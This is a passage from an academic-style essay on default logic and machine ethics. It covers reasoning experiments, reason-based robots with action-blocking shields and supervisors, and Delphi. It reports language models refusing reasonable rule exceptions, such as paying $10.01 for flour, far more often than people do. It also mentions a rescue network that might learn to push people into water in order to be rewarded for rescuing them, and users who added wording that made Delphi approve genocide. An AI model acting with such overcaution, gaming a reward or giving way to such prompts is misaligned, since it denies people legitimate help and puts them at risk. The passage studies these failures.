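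The problem is greater when the numbers decide the outcome. Yu and colleagues apply their system to a custody dispute in which a child is closer to the father but the mother lives in a better school district. The bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the school has a justifying weight of 6 and a requiring weight of 2. Both parents are permissible choices, so the system compares how far each parent's justifying weight exceeds the other's requiring weight. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so he gets custody. If the school's justifying weight were 9, the mother would get custody. Yu and colleagues say that their weights only illustrate the mechanism, but a court would need to know where such numbers came from.

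Requiring the same weights in every case would give the numbers more meaning. Suppose people think the car should not steer to avoid two pedestrians who broke the rule, but should steer to avoid three. If the passenger counts as 1.0, each pedestrian must count for more than a third and less than a half. Then the car should injure two passengers to avoid six such pedestrians, and people may disagree. If they do, either the weights are wrong or the designer has to identify a further fact that makes a difference. A holist can accept this method, because Graff's attenuators let a reason's strength vary as long as a stated fact explains the change.

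If a designer instead changes a weight whenever it gives an unwelcome verdict, without adding any such fact, the weights can be made to match any verdicts people give, but they would only record those verdicts. Knoks and colleagues found that almost none of their principles hold for any of the six rules when weights may vary freely between contexts.

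## Whether people reason by defaults

A designer who only wants the right verdicts can choose rules by how well they work, but the claim that default logic models moral reasoning is also a claim about people, and psychologists can test it. Many of their experiments concern everyday conclusions rather than moral ones, and the best known is about a woman who has an essay to write.

### An essay and a closed library

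The psychologist Ruth Byrne published the "suppression task" in 1989. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) describes three groups of participants. The first read that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. The second also read that if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library. The third read the first group's statements and also that if the library stays open, she will study late there. Participants then chose what necessarily follows: she will study late, she will not, or she may or may not.

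Byrne also tested whether participants told that the woman is studying late would conclude that she has an essay, which is an invalid inference. The table gives the percentage who drew each conclusion.

| Extra premise | From "essay" to "studies late" (valid) | From "studies late" to "essay" (invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 71 |
| About a textbook | 96 | 13 |
| About the library staying open | 38 | 54 |

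In classical logic, the extra premises don't affect the valid inference. Yet most people who read about the library's opening hours no longer drew it. According to *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023), Byrne argued that extra premises suppress valid inferences in the same way as they suppress fallacies. She took this as evidence against the theory that people have rules of inference in their heads. On her view, people build mental models of the possibilities the premises describe, and the remark about opening hours makes them think of a possibility in which the woman has an essay but the library is shut.

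Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, a psychologist and a logician, gave a nonmonotonic account of the same answers in the 2000s. They read each conditional as a rule that holds if nothing abnormal is going on:

- essay ∧ ¬ab₁ → library
- open ∧ ¬ab₂ → library

Here "ab" means that something abnormal interferes with the rule. The reader assumes that nothing interferes unless the premises suggest otherwise.

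1. With only the essay rule, nothing in the premises suggests an abnormality, so the reader concludes that the woman will study late.
2. The premise about opening hours reminds the reader that nobody can study in a closed library. The reader adds "¬open → ab₁" and, since the woman also needs a reason to go, "¬essay → ab₂".
3. The reader assumes that the stated conditions are the only ones that matter. The woman therefore studies late if and only if she has an essay and the library is open.
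4. The premises leave open whether the library is open, so the conclusion no longer follows.

The assumption in step 3 also explains the fallacy. If an essay is the only reason to study late, someone who is studying late must have one, but the textbook premise adds another possible reason. On this account, the premise about opening hours should not change the rate of the fallacy, but the rate fell from 71 to 54 per cent. The account also does not by itself explain why 38 per cent of the people given the opening-hours premise still drew the valid conclusion. *A Quantitative Symbolic Approach to Individual Human Reasoning* (2022) deals with such differences by adding optional rules that only some reasoners apply.

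### Other explanations of the same answers

Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, doubt that people reason like a logic program. Rules in the programs these accounts use cannot conclude "A or B", and finding what follows from the programs requires fixed points or completions, which Furbach and Schon suspect most people cannot work out.

They also describe evidence that people reason differently with different kinds of rule. In the Wason selection task, participants decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Fewer than 25 per cent get it right when the rule connects vowels with even numbers, but 75 per cent do when it forbids people under 21 to drink beer. R.M., a patient with brain damage, did about as well as other people on rules about taking precautions but much worse on social rules like the one about beer. If the mind has separate mechanisms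 for separate kinds of rule, results about libraries may not apply to promises.

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offer a probabilistic alternative, in which "if she has an essay, she will study late" means that she is likely to study late if she has an essay. Suppose a reader puts that probability at 95 per cent, then wonders about the library's opening hours and lowers it to 60 (both numbers are invented). The reader may then not draw the conclusion, although no exception has blocked a rule. *Reasoning with Fundamental Rights* (Gazzo Castañeda, Stemmler and Knauff, 2017) summarises further findings that fit this account. People withdraw a conclusion more readily when they know of more exceptions, and when those exceptions are more frequent or come to mind more easily. In default logic, one exception is enough to block a rule, and further exceptions make no difference. A defender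 of defaults could reply that the more exceptions there are, the more likely a reader is to think of one.

Some accounts keep classical logic. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, treat "if" as a strict conditional that covers only the possibilities the conversation leaves open. Mentioning opening hours widens those possibilities. In Alchourrón's analysis, a new antecedent similarly changes the unstated assumptions. *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning* also separates defeasible inference from nonmonotonic logic, since people who hear that Tweety is an ostrich may reject the premise that all birds fly.

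### Drills, journals and Republican Quakers

A later series of experiments, unlike the suppression task, was designed to test default logic. In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems, with the answers that a nonmonotonic logic was supposed to give. In the simplest problem, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. The accepted answer is that B is on the table, because an exception for one block does not affect the conclusion about the other.

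Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, gave 80 psychology students everyday versions of four such problems. In one, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where to look for the Black & Decker. Of all answers, 58.5 per cent followed the default, 10 per cent followed the exception, 17.6 per cent were "can't tell" and the rest fell into none of these groups. The share that followed the default was highest, at 76 per cent, when students knew only that the exception was not in its usual place. It was lowest, at 45 per cent, when they knew where the exception was and the two objects had more in common.

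Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, analysed answers from 69 people to find out which similarities matter. In one story, medical journals are usually in the Health Sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is kept elsewhere, and participants have to say where *Drug Developments* is. When the stories gave no similarities, 70 per cent of answers followed the default. This fell to 54 per cent with superficial similarities, such as light-blue covers, and to 45 per cent with similarities that could explain the exception, such as both journals being expensive and copies having gone missing.

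Default logic can represent the last case if a designer adds a rule that excludes the library default for journals that people steal. The participants seem to have worked out something like that rule from one exception. Horty's theory determines what follows once the rule is there, but not how anyone infers one exception from another. Elio and Pelletier suggest that a reasoner first explains why the known exception violated the default, then asks whether the explanation covers the new case.

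Their 1993 pilot data also include the Nixon Diamond. The accepted answer is that we can't tell whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist, but half the participants gave a definite answer, and they divided evenly between "pacifist" and "hawk". Credulous reasoners who picked an extension at random would produce that split, but so would people who disagreed about whether religion or party matters more.

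### Whether a logic should answer to what people do

Pelletier and Elio (1996) argue that in default reasoning, unlike deduction, the conclusions people draw define what an artificial reasoner is supposed to achieve. A logician could otherwise conclude from these percentages that many people get the problems wrong. In *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default* (1997), they object that AI researchers justify their work by pointing to people's skill at default reasoning but then make no use of evidence about it. They defend their position again in *The case for psychologism in default and inheritance reasoning* (2005). Psychologism is the view that logic depends on facts about how people think.

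The traditional reply is that logic is about how we ought to reason, whatever people do. *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences* gives an example of the kind of argument in dispute, that we ought to guess in the Wason task because more intelligent people are more likely to guess. The conclusion needs a further premise about why we should copy them. In *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, Wheeler denies that logic sets the norms for reasoning as such, but does not make it a branch of psychology. Wheeler treats a logic as a language for representing things, and how to apply it is a separate question.

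Pelletier and Elio's argument is strongest where no other standard is available. We can judge a deduction by its validity, regardless of how many people accept it, but we can't judge default inferences this way because a good one sometimes leads to a false conclusion. A designer can still judge a default by how often it fails and how much harm the failures do, as with the presumption of innocence. Neither measure depends on what most people would infer.

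The 1993 experiment also suggests that people don't want machines to copy them exactly. Half the students said what a robot should conclude, and the other half said what they would conclude themselves. The robot group chose "can't tell" more often on two of the four problems (22.5 and 27.5 per cent, against 13.7 and 15) and applied the default more often on the other two.

### Offenders with an excuse

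German criminal law resembles a default theory. One part of the penal code contains the rules on particular offences, and another contains general excuses, such as insanity and self-defence. Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff (2015), in *Defeasible reasoning with legal conditionals*, tested whether people treat the offence rules as defaults and the excuses as exceptions. In their first experiment, 22 lawyers and advanced law students and 26 laypeople judged 48 problems like this one: anyone who kills another person should be punished for manslaughter; Bob killed someone; Bob is schizophrenic and had a delusion that the person was attacking him. Should Bob be punished for manslaughter?

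A second experiment varied how much moral outrage the offence provoked. The lawyers followed the penal code regardless. Laypeople accepted excuses for minor offences such as illegal gambling, but often disregarded them for more outrageous ones such as mistreating someone in one's care. In a third experiment, laypeople had trouble thinking of excuses for the most outrageous offences. Gazzo Castañeda's thesis, *Should the person be punished?*, adds that laypeople were more willing to consider excuses for these offences when asked whether the offender *will* be punished.

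In Horty's terms, the lawyers treat an excuse as excluding the punishment rule, however serious the offence. Laypeople seem to weigh the excuse against that rule, and the rule wins when outrage gives it a higher priority. Gazzo Castañeda and her colleagues prefer the explanation that people feel safer when offenders are punished, and that for outrageous offences this benefit outweighs the risk of punishing someone unjustly. The verdicts fit both explanations. Either way, a machine that modelled laypeople accurately would sometimes punish people whom the law excuses, which is a good reason not to make human practice the only standard.

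The 2017 experiments on fundamental rights are harder to explain by a fixed ranking. Forty laypeople considered 16 conflicts between rights, drawn from cases before the German constitutional court. In one, a tenant wants to put up a satellite dish to get news from home, and the landlady objects that it is her building. A separate group rated how outrageous it would be to violate each right. In 11 of the 16 conflicts, people preferred the right whose violation was rated more outrageous.

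In a second experiment, Gazzo Castañeda and colleagues used four pairs of real cases. Both cases in a pair involved the same two rights, but the court had decided them differently. Forty laypeople and forty lawyers judged the cases, and they tended to protect whichever right they thought would be violated more seriously in each case. This resembles a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which divides the seriousness of violating one right by the importance of protecting the other. Horty's context-dependent priorities could match the court's decisions, unlike any single ranking of rights, but someone would have to write a default for every fact that matters.

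### Jumping the queue

People sometimes accept exceptions that neither a ranking nor a comparison of burdens seems to explain. At a busy deli, a customer can probably skip the queue to get a glass of tap water but not to buy a soda, even if both would cause the same delay. A natural explanation is that the queue exists to share out the deli's main service, and the customer who wants water isn't competing for it.

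Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, tested 25 reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. They recruited 407 people online and analysed answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. Participants said whether each person could jump the queue. They also rated how jumping it would affect that person, the others in the queue and everyone combined, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

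The share of people who allowed an exception varied by degrees across the 25 reasons. The rule "you may jump the queue unless you want its main service" did not account for this variation, so the purpose of a queue, at least when stated that simply, cannot be the whole explanation. Participants were less willing to allow queue-jumping when they expected worse effects on others, which fits a weighing of harms. But the benefit to the person jumping the queue had no clear influence, as it would in a full weighing of harms and benefits. Participants' judgments correlated most strongly with their answers about whether people would be worse off if everyone did the same. This resembles Hooker and Kim's test, which is whether the reasons would still apply if everyone did the same.

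Awad and colleagues conclude that people combine quick rules with slower thinking about outcomes and about what everyone could agree to. They take the graded results as a sign that people don't use a simple rule. However, each participant could answer only yes or no, so an even split could also mean that half of them follow one simple rule and half another. The correlations don't show which came first, the verdicts or the ratings. People may have decided that queue-jumping was wrong and then rated its effects to match. Asking for the ratings before or after the verdicts made no difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered the effects when they judged, but the order would also make no difference if the ratings played no part in the judgement.

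### The same verdicts from different processes

These results rule out the theory that people treat "if" as a classical conditional and reason only from the stated premises. They also rule out the theory that people judge queue-jumping by an exceptionless ban. But Byrne's percentages alone are roughly what we would expect from defaults, mental models, probabilities or a change of context. Default logic is especially hard to test against people's verdicts, because a researcher who sees an unexpected answer can always add another default or change a priority. A good fit is strong evidence only if the researcher chose the defaults before seeing the answers.

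Other kinds of data can narrow the choice. If laypeople cannot think of an excuse for a terrible crime, the excuse may never enter their reasoning, and then we need no priority to explain why it doesn't change their verdict. Decision times could help too, since weighing and rejecting an excuse should take longer than never considering it. Someone who claims only that default logic captures the reasons that justify a verdict can accept any of these findings, because they concern the steps people go through, but cannot then cite the suppression task as support.

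## Whether a machine must act for the right reasons

Default logic might be the right design for a machine even if it does not describe how people think, because a machine may need to reach good verdicts for good reasons. Kant distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper charges a child the same price as everyone else, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant denied that this act has moral worth, because the shopkeeper does not do it from duty.

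Moral worth is a kind of credit, and delivery robots aren't built to earn credit. But the shopkeeper's motive also matters for a practical reason, because he may overcharge the child as soon as he can profit from it unnoticed. A parent who sends a child to the shop should care about that, whatever they think of moral worth.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph. The photograph documents the horrors of war, but it also shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who is still alive. Suppose two programs leave the post up. One finds that the photograph's historical importance outweighs the child's nakedness, while the other fails to detect that the picture shows a child. Leaving the post up may be right, but the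 program that missed the child will also leave up pictures of children taken by abusers.

Someone who cares only about verdicts can accept this argument. The faulty program will give wrong verdicts on other photographs, so a large enough test should expose it. On this view, a program's reasons matter as evidence of how it will decide untested cases. The need to justify a decision is harder to explain in terms of verdicts alone. If Kim Phúc asks why the photograph is still up, "the software did not detect you" does not justify the decision, even if the program never processes another picture like it.

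Programs that act alike can also differ in which alternatives they permit. In Baum and Slavkovik's example, if historical preservation matters most, leaving the post up is the only permissible option. A different program might give 4 points to leaving it up and 3 to removing it, and permit any option with a positive score. It would also leave the post up, but it would count removing it as permissible too.

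### Correcting a robot with reasons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers who want the program to behave morally often add moral rewards, such as points for a rescue and a penalty for a collision. *Acting for the Right Reasons* objects that this requires assigning a number to the moral quality of every action, and that the resulting agent has no explicit justification for what it does.

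The paper's alternative is to filter the learner's actions through Horty's logic. Its robot, the agent at the bridge described earlier, has to carry a parcel to the other side. If the robot steps onto a square where someone is standing, that person falls into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the robot pulls them out. At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It takes the morally relevant facts from the current state of the simulation, such as "there is a person in the water".
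2. For each duty that these facts trigger, it looks up the moves that could begin to fulfil that duty. If no move would serve all the duties in a group, it adds to its facts that they conflict.
3. It works out the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. It blocks every move that does not fit all the duties in that scenario. From the remaining moves, the learner picks the one that best serves the delivery.

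Engineers call a filter like this a shield. Suppose one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, in the robot's way. The robot can begin a rescue only by moving "down", but the duty to wait rules out that move, so the duties conflict. If the robot picks the scenario in which it waits, the filter blocks "down" and lets it move left, right or up, stay where it is, or pull out anyone within reach.

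The moral judge then tells the robot which duty it should have fulfilled and which fact was the reason for it, in this case "rescue, because there is a person in the water". The robot adds the default "person in the water → rescue" if its theory lacks it. It also ranks this default above every default in the scenario it acted on. The robot starts with no defaults, so its whole theory comes from such corrections.

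From a penalty, the robot would have learned that its move was bad but not why. The judge instead identifies the fact that mattered, so the correction applies to every later situation with someone in the water. This can also make a correction too broad. If the robot had also been acting on a default about keeping the parcel dry, the update would rank rescue above that default too, although the judge never mentioned the parcel. The ranking is also the same in every context, whereas Horty's full theory can derive rankings from the facts. If the judge later reversed the correction, each default would rank above the other. *Acting for the Right Reasons* leaves inconsistent feedback to future work.

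The paper also distinguishes two kinds of justification. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. The filter guarantees only internal justification. If a judge taught the robot "person on the bridge → push", its pushes would be internally justified.

### The bridge simulations

The 2024 paper reported no experiments. Dargasz built the robot, tested it in simulation, and added neural networks that turn its duties into movements. One network predicts which moves would push someone off the bridge, so the filter can block them. Another takes control whenever the robot has a duty to rescue someone, and a third handles deliveries.

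The main experiment used a seven-by-seven grid world. Dargasz trained the networks first, then gave the robot 100 runs of feedback from her simulated judge, which ranked rescuing people above not pushing them. The robot learned both defaults and the ranking. Dargasz then tested it over 1,000 runs.

For comparison, Dargasz trained a robot on rewards alone, using a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The method calculates how heavily to weight the moral rewards so that the highest-scoring strategy always puts moral duties before the delivery. The table also includes two tests in which she trained both robots in one version of the world and then changed it. The last column gives the number of rescues and the number of runs in which someone ended up in the water.

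| Test (1,000 runs each) | Robot | Deliveries | Pushes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same world as in training | Reason-based | 1,000 | 44 | 631 of 631 |
| | Reward-trained | 1,000 | 0 | 874 of 874 |
| People fall in at a new place | Reason-based | 1,000 | 0 | 99 of 396 |
| | Reward-trained | 1,000 | 7 | 61 of 791 |
| A standing person blocks the other bridge | Reason-based | 1,000 | 438 | Not reported |
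| | Reward-trained | 477 | 195 | Not reported |

When the world stayed the same, the reward-trained robot did better. If someone was in its way on the bridge, it waited one step for them to move and still reached the drowning person in time. It also made more rescues because it learned where people would fall in and waited there, whereas the reason-based robot often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

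The reason-based robot pushed people 44 times, matching the 44 conflicts it detected, and it could probably have avoided every push. Dargasz defines the duty as rescuing people as fast as possible, so only the move selected by the rescue network counts as fulfilling it. If that move would push someone, the robot registers a conflict, and the ranking puts the rescue first. If any rescue in time had counted, the robot could have satisfied both duties by waiting one step. The lecturer likewise had to settle whether two acts were compatible before weighing them. Dargasz suggests accepting a slower rescue if its expected success exceeds some threshold, though someone would then have to choose the threshold on moral grounds.

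Dargasz defends the robot's ranking on the grounds that the judge did not know how long people could survive in the water. The reward-trained robot had picked this up from the simulation, and she regards its waiting as overfitting, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of its training world that may not hold elsewhere. The worry is reasonable, but she could not test it directly with random drowning times because the reward method she used works only in worlds without chance.

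She did test her own robot with chance added. Each run began with a conflict between the two duties, and a collision had a 50 per cent chance of knocking the person into the water. When people in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the robot made 761 successful rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed someone in 456 times. It made 719 rescues when the chance of drowning was 11 per cent and only 413 when it was 30 per cent, and pushed someone in about 450 times at each of these rates.

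The robot applied the same ranking throughout, which Dargasz counts as "moral robustness". She defines this as a guarantee that morally significant changes in behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in circumstances. A robot that reversed its priorities when the risk rose from 10 to 11 per cent would clearly violate this. But the robot still pushes people just as often once most rescue attempts fail, which seems a significant change in circumstances. Dargasz accepts that ignoring the likely consequences is a serious limitation.

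The tests in changed worlds bear most directly on the argument that bad reasons fail in new cases. When people began falling in at a new place, the reason-based robot had the right reason, as a default in its theory, but failed most of the time because its rescue network kept sending it to the old place. It was easier to repair than the reward-trained robot, because Dargasz only had to retrain the rescue network, while for the other she had to recalculate the moral weight and train a new network from scratch.

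The networks that carry out the duties learn from rewards, so they can reintroduce the problem that the judge's reasons were supposed to solve. Dargasz points out that a network rewarded for each rescue might learn to push people into the water so that it can pull them out. She avoided this by giving the reward only when nobody was left in the water. Otherwise, the robot could have had a sound theory and still behaved terribly.

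She also tried a larger grid with three bridges and four people. The robot completed all 1,000 deliveries, pushed people 40 times, and made 568 rescues in the 577 runs where someone was in the water. The reward method did not finish calculating the moral weight within her two-hour limit. No experiment used a human judge or more than two duties. The simulation supplied the morally relevant facts directly, so the results show that the design works when it does not have to recognise those facts itself.

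### Learning how much each reason counts

The bridge robot learns reasons and their ranking from a judge who states them. Another approach is to give the machine the reasons and let it learn their weights from verdicts. Streit's *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (2024) builds a learning agent on a formal model of weighing reasons and tests its accuracy and robustness. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit give figures for such an agent in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*.

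In their example, your mother gives you a piece of cake and makes you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is looking at it, though she stole a toy earlier today. The reasons for eating the cake are your promise and your pleasure, each with a weight of 2. The reasons for giving it to your niece are her hunger, with a weight of 3, and her pleasure, with a weight of 2. The theft is a reason against giving it to her, with a weight of 3. Then two further facts come in:

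- Your mother releases you from the promise, which reduces its weight to zero, leaving 2 in favour of eating the cake.
- Your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the weight of that reason from 3 to 1. The total for giving her the cake is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

So you should give her the cake. If your mother had not released you, both options would have scored 4 and been permissible.

The agent starts with a diagram of which facts count for or against which options, and which facts change the weight of others. It finds the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm scores a population of candidates, each a full set of weights, by how many training cases they get right. It then creates new candidates by mixing parts of good ones and making random changes. Alcaraz and colleagues ran it for 100 generations on 200 training cases, then tested the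 result on 300 new cases, with five options in every case.

They had to generate the cases artificially from random diagrams whose weights they knew but the agent did not. The agent predicted the permissible options in about 90 per cent of new cases with 50 considerations, and in well over 80 per cent with 100. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the correct answer with a random one in up to 40 per cent of the training cases. The agent then scored between 90 and 95 per cent, depending on the formula it used to combine weights.

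Much of this accuracy came from the diagram. When Alcaraz and colleagues weighted every consideration equally and did no training, the system was still right in 62 to 73 per cent of cases. Learning the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. Much of what a moral learner would need to find out is therefore supplied in the test, because someone has to specify which facts are reasons and what they are reasons for. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest asking experts such as professional ethicists to do this. They have not yet tried the agent on real moral judgements.

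In another experiment, Alcaraz and colleagues compared four formulas for how one fact strengthens or weakens another, and sometimes generated the cases with one formula while the agent learned with another. The agent's accuracy was between 92.7 and 95.7 per cent with mismatched formulas, and between 90.3 and 94.7 per cent with matching ones. An agent with the wrong account of how the facts interact therefore predicted the answers at least as well as one with the right account. They call this good news because it means that designers need not worry much about choosing the right formula, but it also shows that accurate verdicts can reveal little about how an agent combines reasons.

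### A supervisor outside the learner

A designer can also use a defeasible logic without claiming that the machine reasons with it. In 2021 Emery Neufeld and colleagues introduced a "normative supervisor" for reinforcement learners. As Dargasz describes it, the learner chooses an action, and the supervisor uses a theorem prover for a defeasible deontic logic to check the action against rules that the designers wrote beforehand. If the action breaks an obligation that still holds, the supervisor blocks it.

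They tried this on the video game Pac-Man, in which a character collects pellets in a maze and can sometimes earn extra points by eating ghosts. In their "vegan" version, a rule forbids eating ghosts. The learner still pursues points, but the supervisor stops it from eating ghosts to get them. Similarly, a speed limiter keeps a lorry within the speed limit even if the driver wants to go faster, but that doesn't show that the driver respects the law.

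The logic here governs what the learner does but is not part of how it chooses. Someone who thinks only conduct matters could therefore use the supervisor and value the logic because it makes rules and exceptions easy to write. A designer can use a defeasible logic without modelling a moral reasoner.

Dargasz contrasts the supervisor with her own robot, which learns its rules from feedback instead of receiving them complete. Her robot can also take up a task such as a rescue, whereas the supervisor only enforces limits. These differences give the logic a larger role in her robot's behaviour, but they do not clearly make the reasoning the robot's own. In one experiment, a person always stood on the left-hand one of two bridges. Dargasz trained the delivery network without the filter and then switched the filter on. The robot kept trying to enter the left-hand bridge, the filter stopped it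 each time, and it made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. After she trained the network with the filter on, the robot used the right-hand bridge and delivered every parcel.

Even then, the delivery network had learned only that one route was closed. The risk of someone drowning played no part in its choice. We can say that the robot as a whole took account of that risk, since the reasoning unit is part of the robot. But we could say the same of a Pac-Man player if we count its supervisor as part of it, so whether a machine has reasons or merely obeys a filter depends partly on where we draw its boundary.

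### Whether a machine has reasons at all

Some philosophers deny that any machine acts for moral reasons, whatever its design. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They think that even if a weapon killed only people whom a soldier could justifiably kill, there would be something wrong with using it, because it would not kill for the reasons that justify the killing.

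Purves and colleagues support this with cases about human soldiers. One soldier joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He obeys all the rules and attacks only legitimate targets, but most people would find it objectionable to send him if someone with better motives could go. Another is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in killing but is unmoved by the harm he does. Purves and colleagues compare the weapon to the sociopath. On one common theory, acting for a reason requires a suitable belief and desire, and on another it requires taking some fact to count in favour of the act. They argue that a machine can meet neither requirement because it lacks the mental states involved.

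The example of the racist soldier only partly supports the view that a machine must act for the right reasons, because much of what disturbs us about him is what he might do when nobody is watching. The shopkeeper raises the same problem, and testing or a reliable filter could reduce it. The sociopath is a better test if we assume he will never break the rules. Some people will still feel that he fails to take his victims' deaths seriously. We can expect a person to care about the people he kills, but a machine's lack of concern is not obviously the same kind of failure. The people who send the machine can still act for good or bad reasons.

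The objection also seems much weaker outside war. If a robot pulls a child from the water, the child has no obvious complaint that the robot lacked a motive. If machines cannot act for moral reasons, that may justify keeping some decisions from them, but it does not show that every moral decision requires a reasoner with motives.

Some researchers have suggested that people would make better decisions with an AI system's help if it explained its outputs by its motivating reasons, the considerations for which it "acted". In a related objection, Graff argues that such explanations are misleading because AI systems do not have motivating reasons on either of the main accounts of what such reasons are. This is compatible with Graff's work on numeric default logic, because a system can represent the reasons that bear on an act without being an agent that acts for them.

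In the bridge case, the robot's maker might tell the person the robot pushed that "the robot cared more about the drowning child". That person might then wrongly imagine that the robot had thought about them and felt some reluctance. They might also blame the robot, although the decision that mattered was the ranking somebody had taught it.

Defenders of reason-based machines can reply that accountability does not require the machine to have motives. Like the lecturer's students, the person in the water is owed an explanation of what outweighed the duty to them and who set the ranking. A record of the robot's default theory and the judge's corrections can provide this without describing the robot as caring about anything. Dargasz accepts that machines lack genuine motives. As a substitute for the trustworthiness we look for in people, she proposes that a robot be reliably competent in its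 moral decisions and built so that it acts on them. She also suggests that observers in an ethical Turing test should see the robot's reasoning as well as its actions.

This reply works only if the record shows what actually determined the action, rather than a plausible explanation composed afterwards. One question about the reasoning that language models write out is whether it meets this condition. Dargasz's robot meets it at the level of duties, because the filter and the rescue network act on the scenario that the reasoning unit selects. The record is less informative about movements. In the test with the standing person on the other bridge, the robot pushed people 438 times without registering any conflict. An investigator could infer that the network for predicting pushes had failed, but could not learn why from the default theory.

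Even a complete record shows only internal justification, so someone still has to ask whether the judge taught the robot good reasons. Dargasz suggests that ethicists could help with the judging, and warns against treating public approval as proof that the reasons are good. Baum and Slavkovik argue that collecting people's moral views still requires hard moral choices about whose views count, how to elicit them and how to combine them, and the person whom the robot pushed could reasonably ask about those choices too.

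## Training language models on verdicts or on reasoning

A language model can learn from verdicts, like those the Andersons' ethicists gave their programs, or from reasons, like those Dargasz's simulated judge gave her robot. Researchers can train one copy of a model on verdicts and another on verdicts with reasons, then compare how the two handle an exception absent from both training sets.

### Delphi

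The best-known attempt to train a language model on verdicts is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. Delphi learned some exceptions that nobody had written down as rules. For example, it labelled helping a friend as acceptable, but not helping a friend spread fake news.

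Adding words to a question could also make Delphi answer badly. People who tried the public demonstration found that it would approve of genocide if they added that this would make everybody happy. Delphi gave verdicts without reasons, so users couldn't tell from its answers why the added words had made a difference. Jiang and colleagues collected further annotations for a second version, Delphi+.

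Delphi's developers presented it as a model of descriptive ethics, intended to predict people's moral judgements, not to prescribe them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that issues moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, even if its training data are a fair sample of opinion. Baum and Slavkovik's question about whose views count therefore applies to Delphi too.

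Later models still had difficulty with exceptions. In 2022 Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested whether language models could predict when people would let someone break a rule, for instance by cutting in line. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports that the models in that study did little better than chance and often predicted that people would always allow the exception or never allow it.

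### Flour for $10.01

DiSorbo and colleagues tested what models decide when they have to apply a rule themselves. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a case that breaks it, and varied how badly the case breaks it over six levels. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and tells you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. In another, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived.

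The researchers put these cases to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Of the people, 92.3 per cent would buy the flour at $10.01, 83.3 per cent would run a red light on an empty road to help someone who had fainted, and 72.7 per cent would accept the torn shirt. The models refused nearly every exception. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, but were still significantly stricter than people in 48 of the 60.

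People's judgments also depended on how far a case broke the rule. When a pizza chain delivered only within ten miles, 90.6 per cent refused a customer who lived 25 miles away, but 59.6 per cent accepted one who lived 10.01 miles away. Graff's numeric weights could represent this more easily than a priority order.

Asking the models to reason made little difference. DiSorbo and colleagues told some of them to use a consequentialist, deontological or virtue-ethics framework. GPT-4o still refused to pay the extra cent under all three. Its stated reasons were, respectively, that the friend might be upset, that following the instruction was a duty, and that respecting the friend's wishes showed trustworthiness. The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This only reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal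 rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

### Labels against explanations

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, training them further on a small set of examples. In one condition the examples were the participants' yes-or-no answers, and in the other they were yes-or-no answers followed by the participants' explanations, such as "It's only a penny more". The table gives the average gap between each model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers trained each model on explanations from one scenario and tested it on the other nine.

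| Model | No fine-tuning | Yes/no answers | Answers with explanations | Explanations, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

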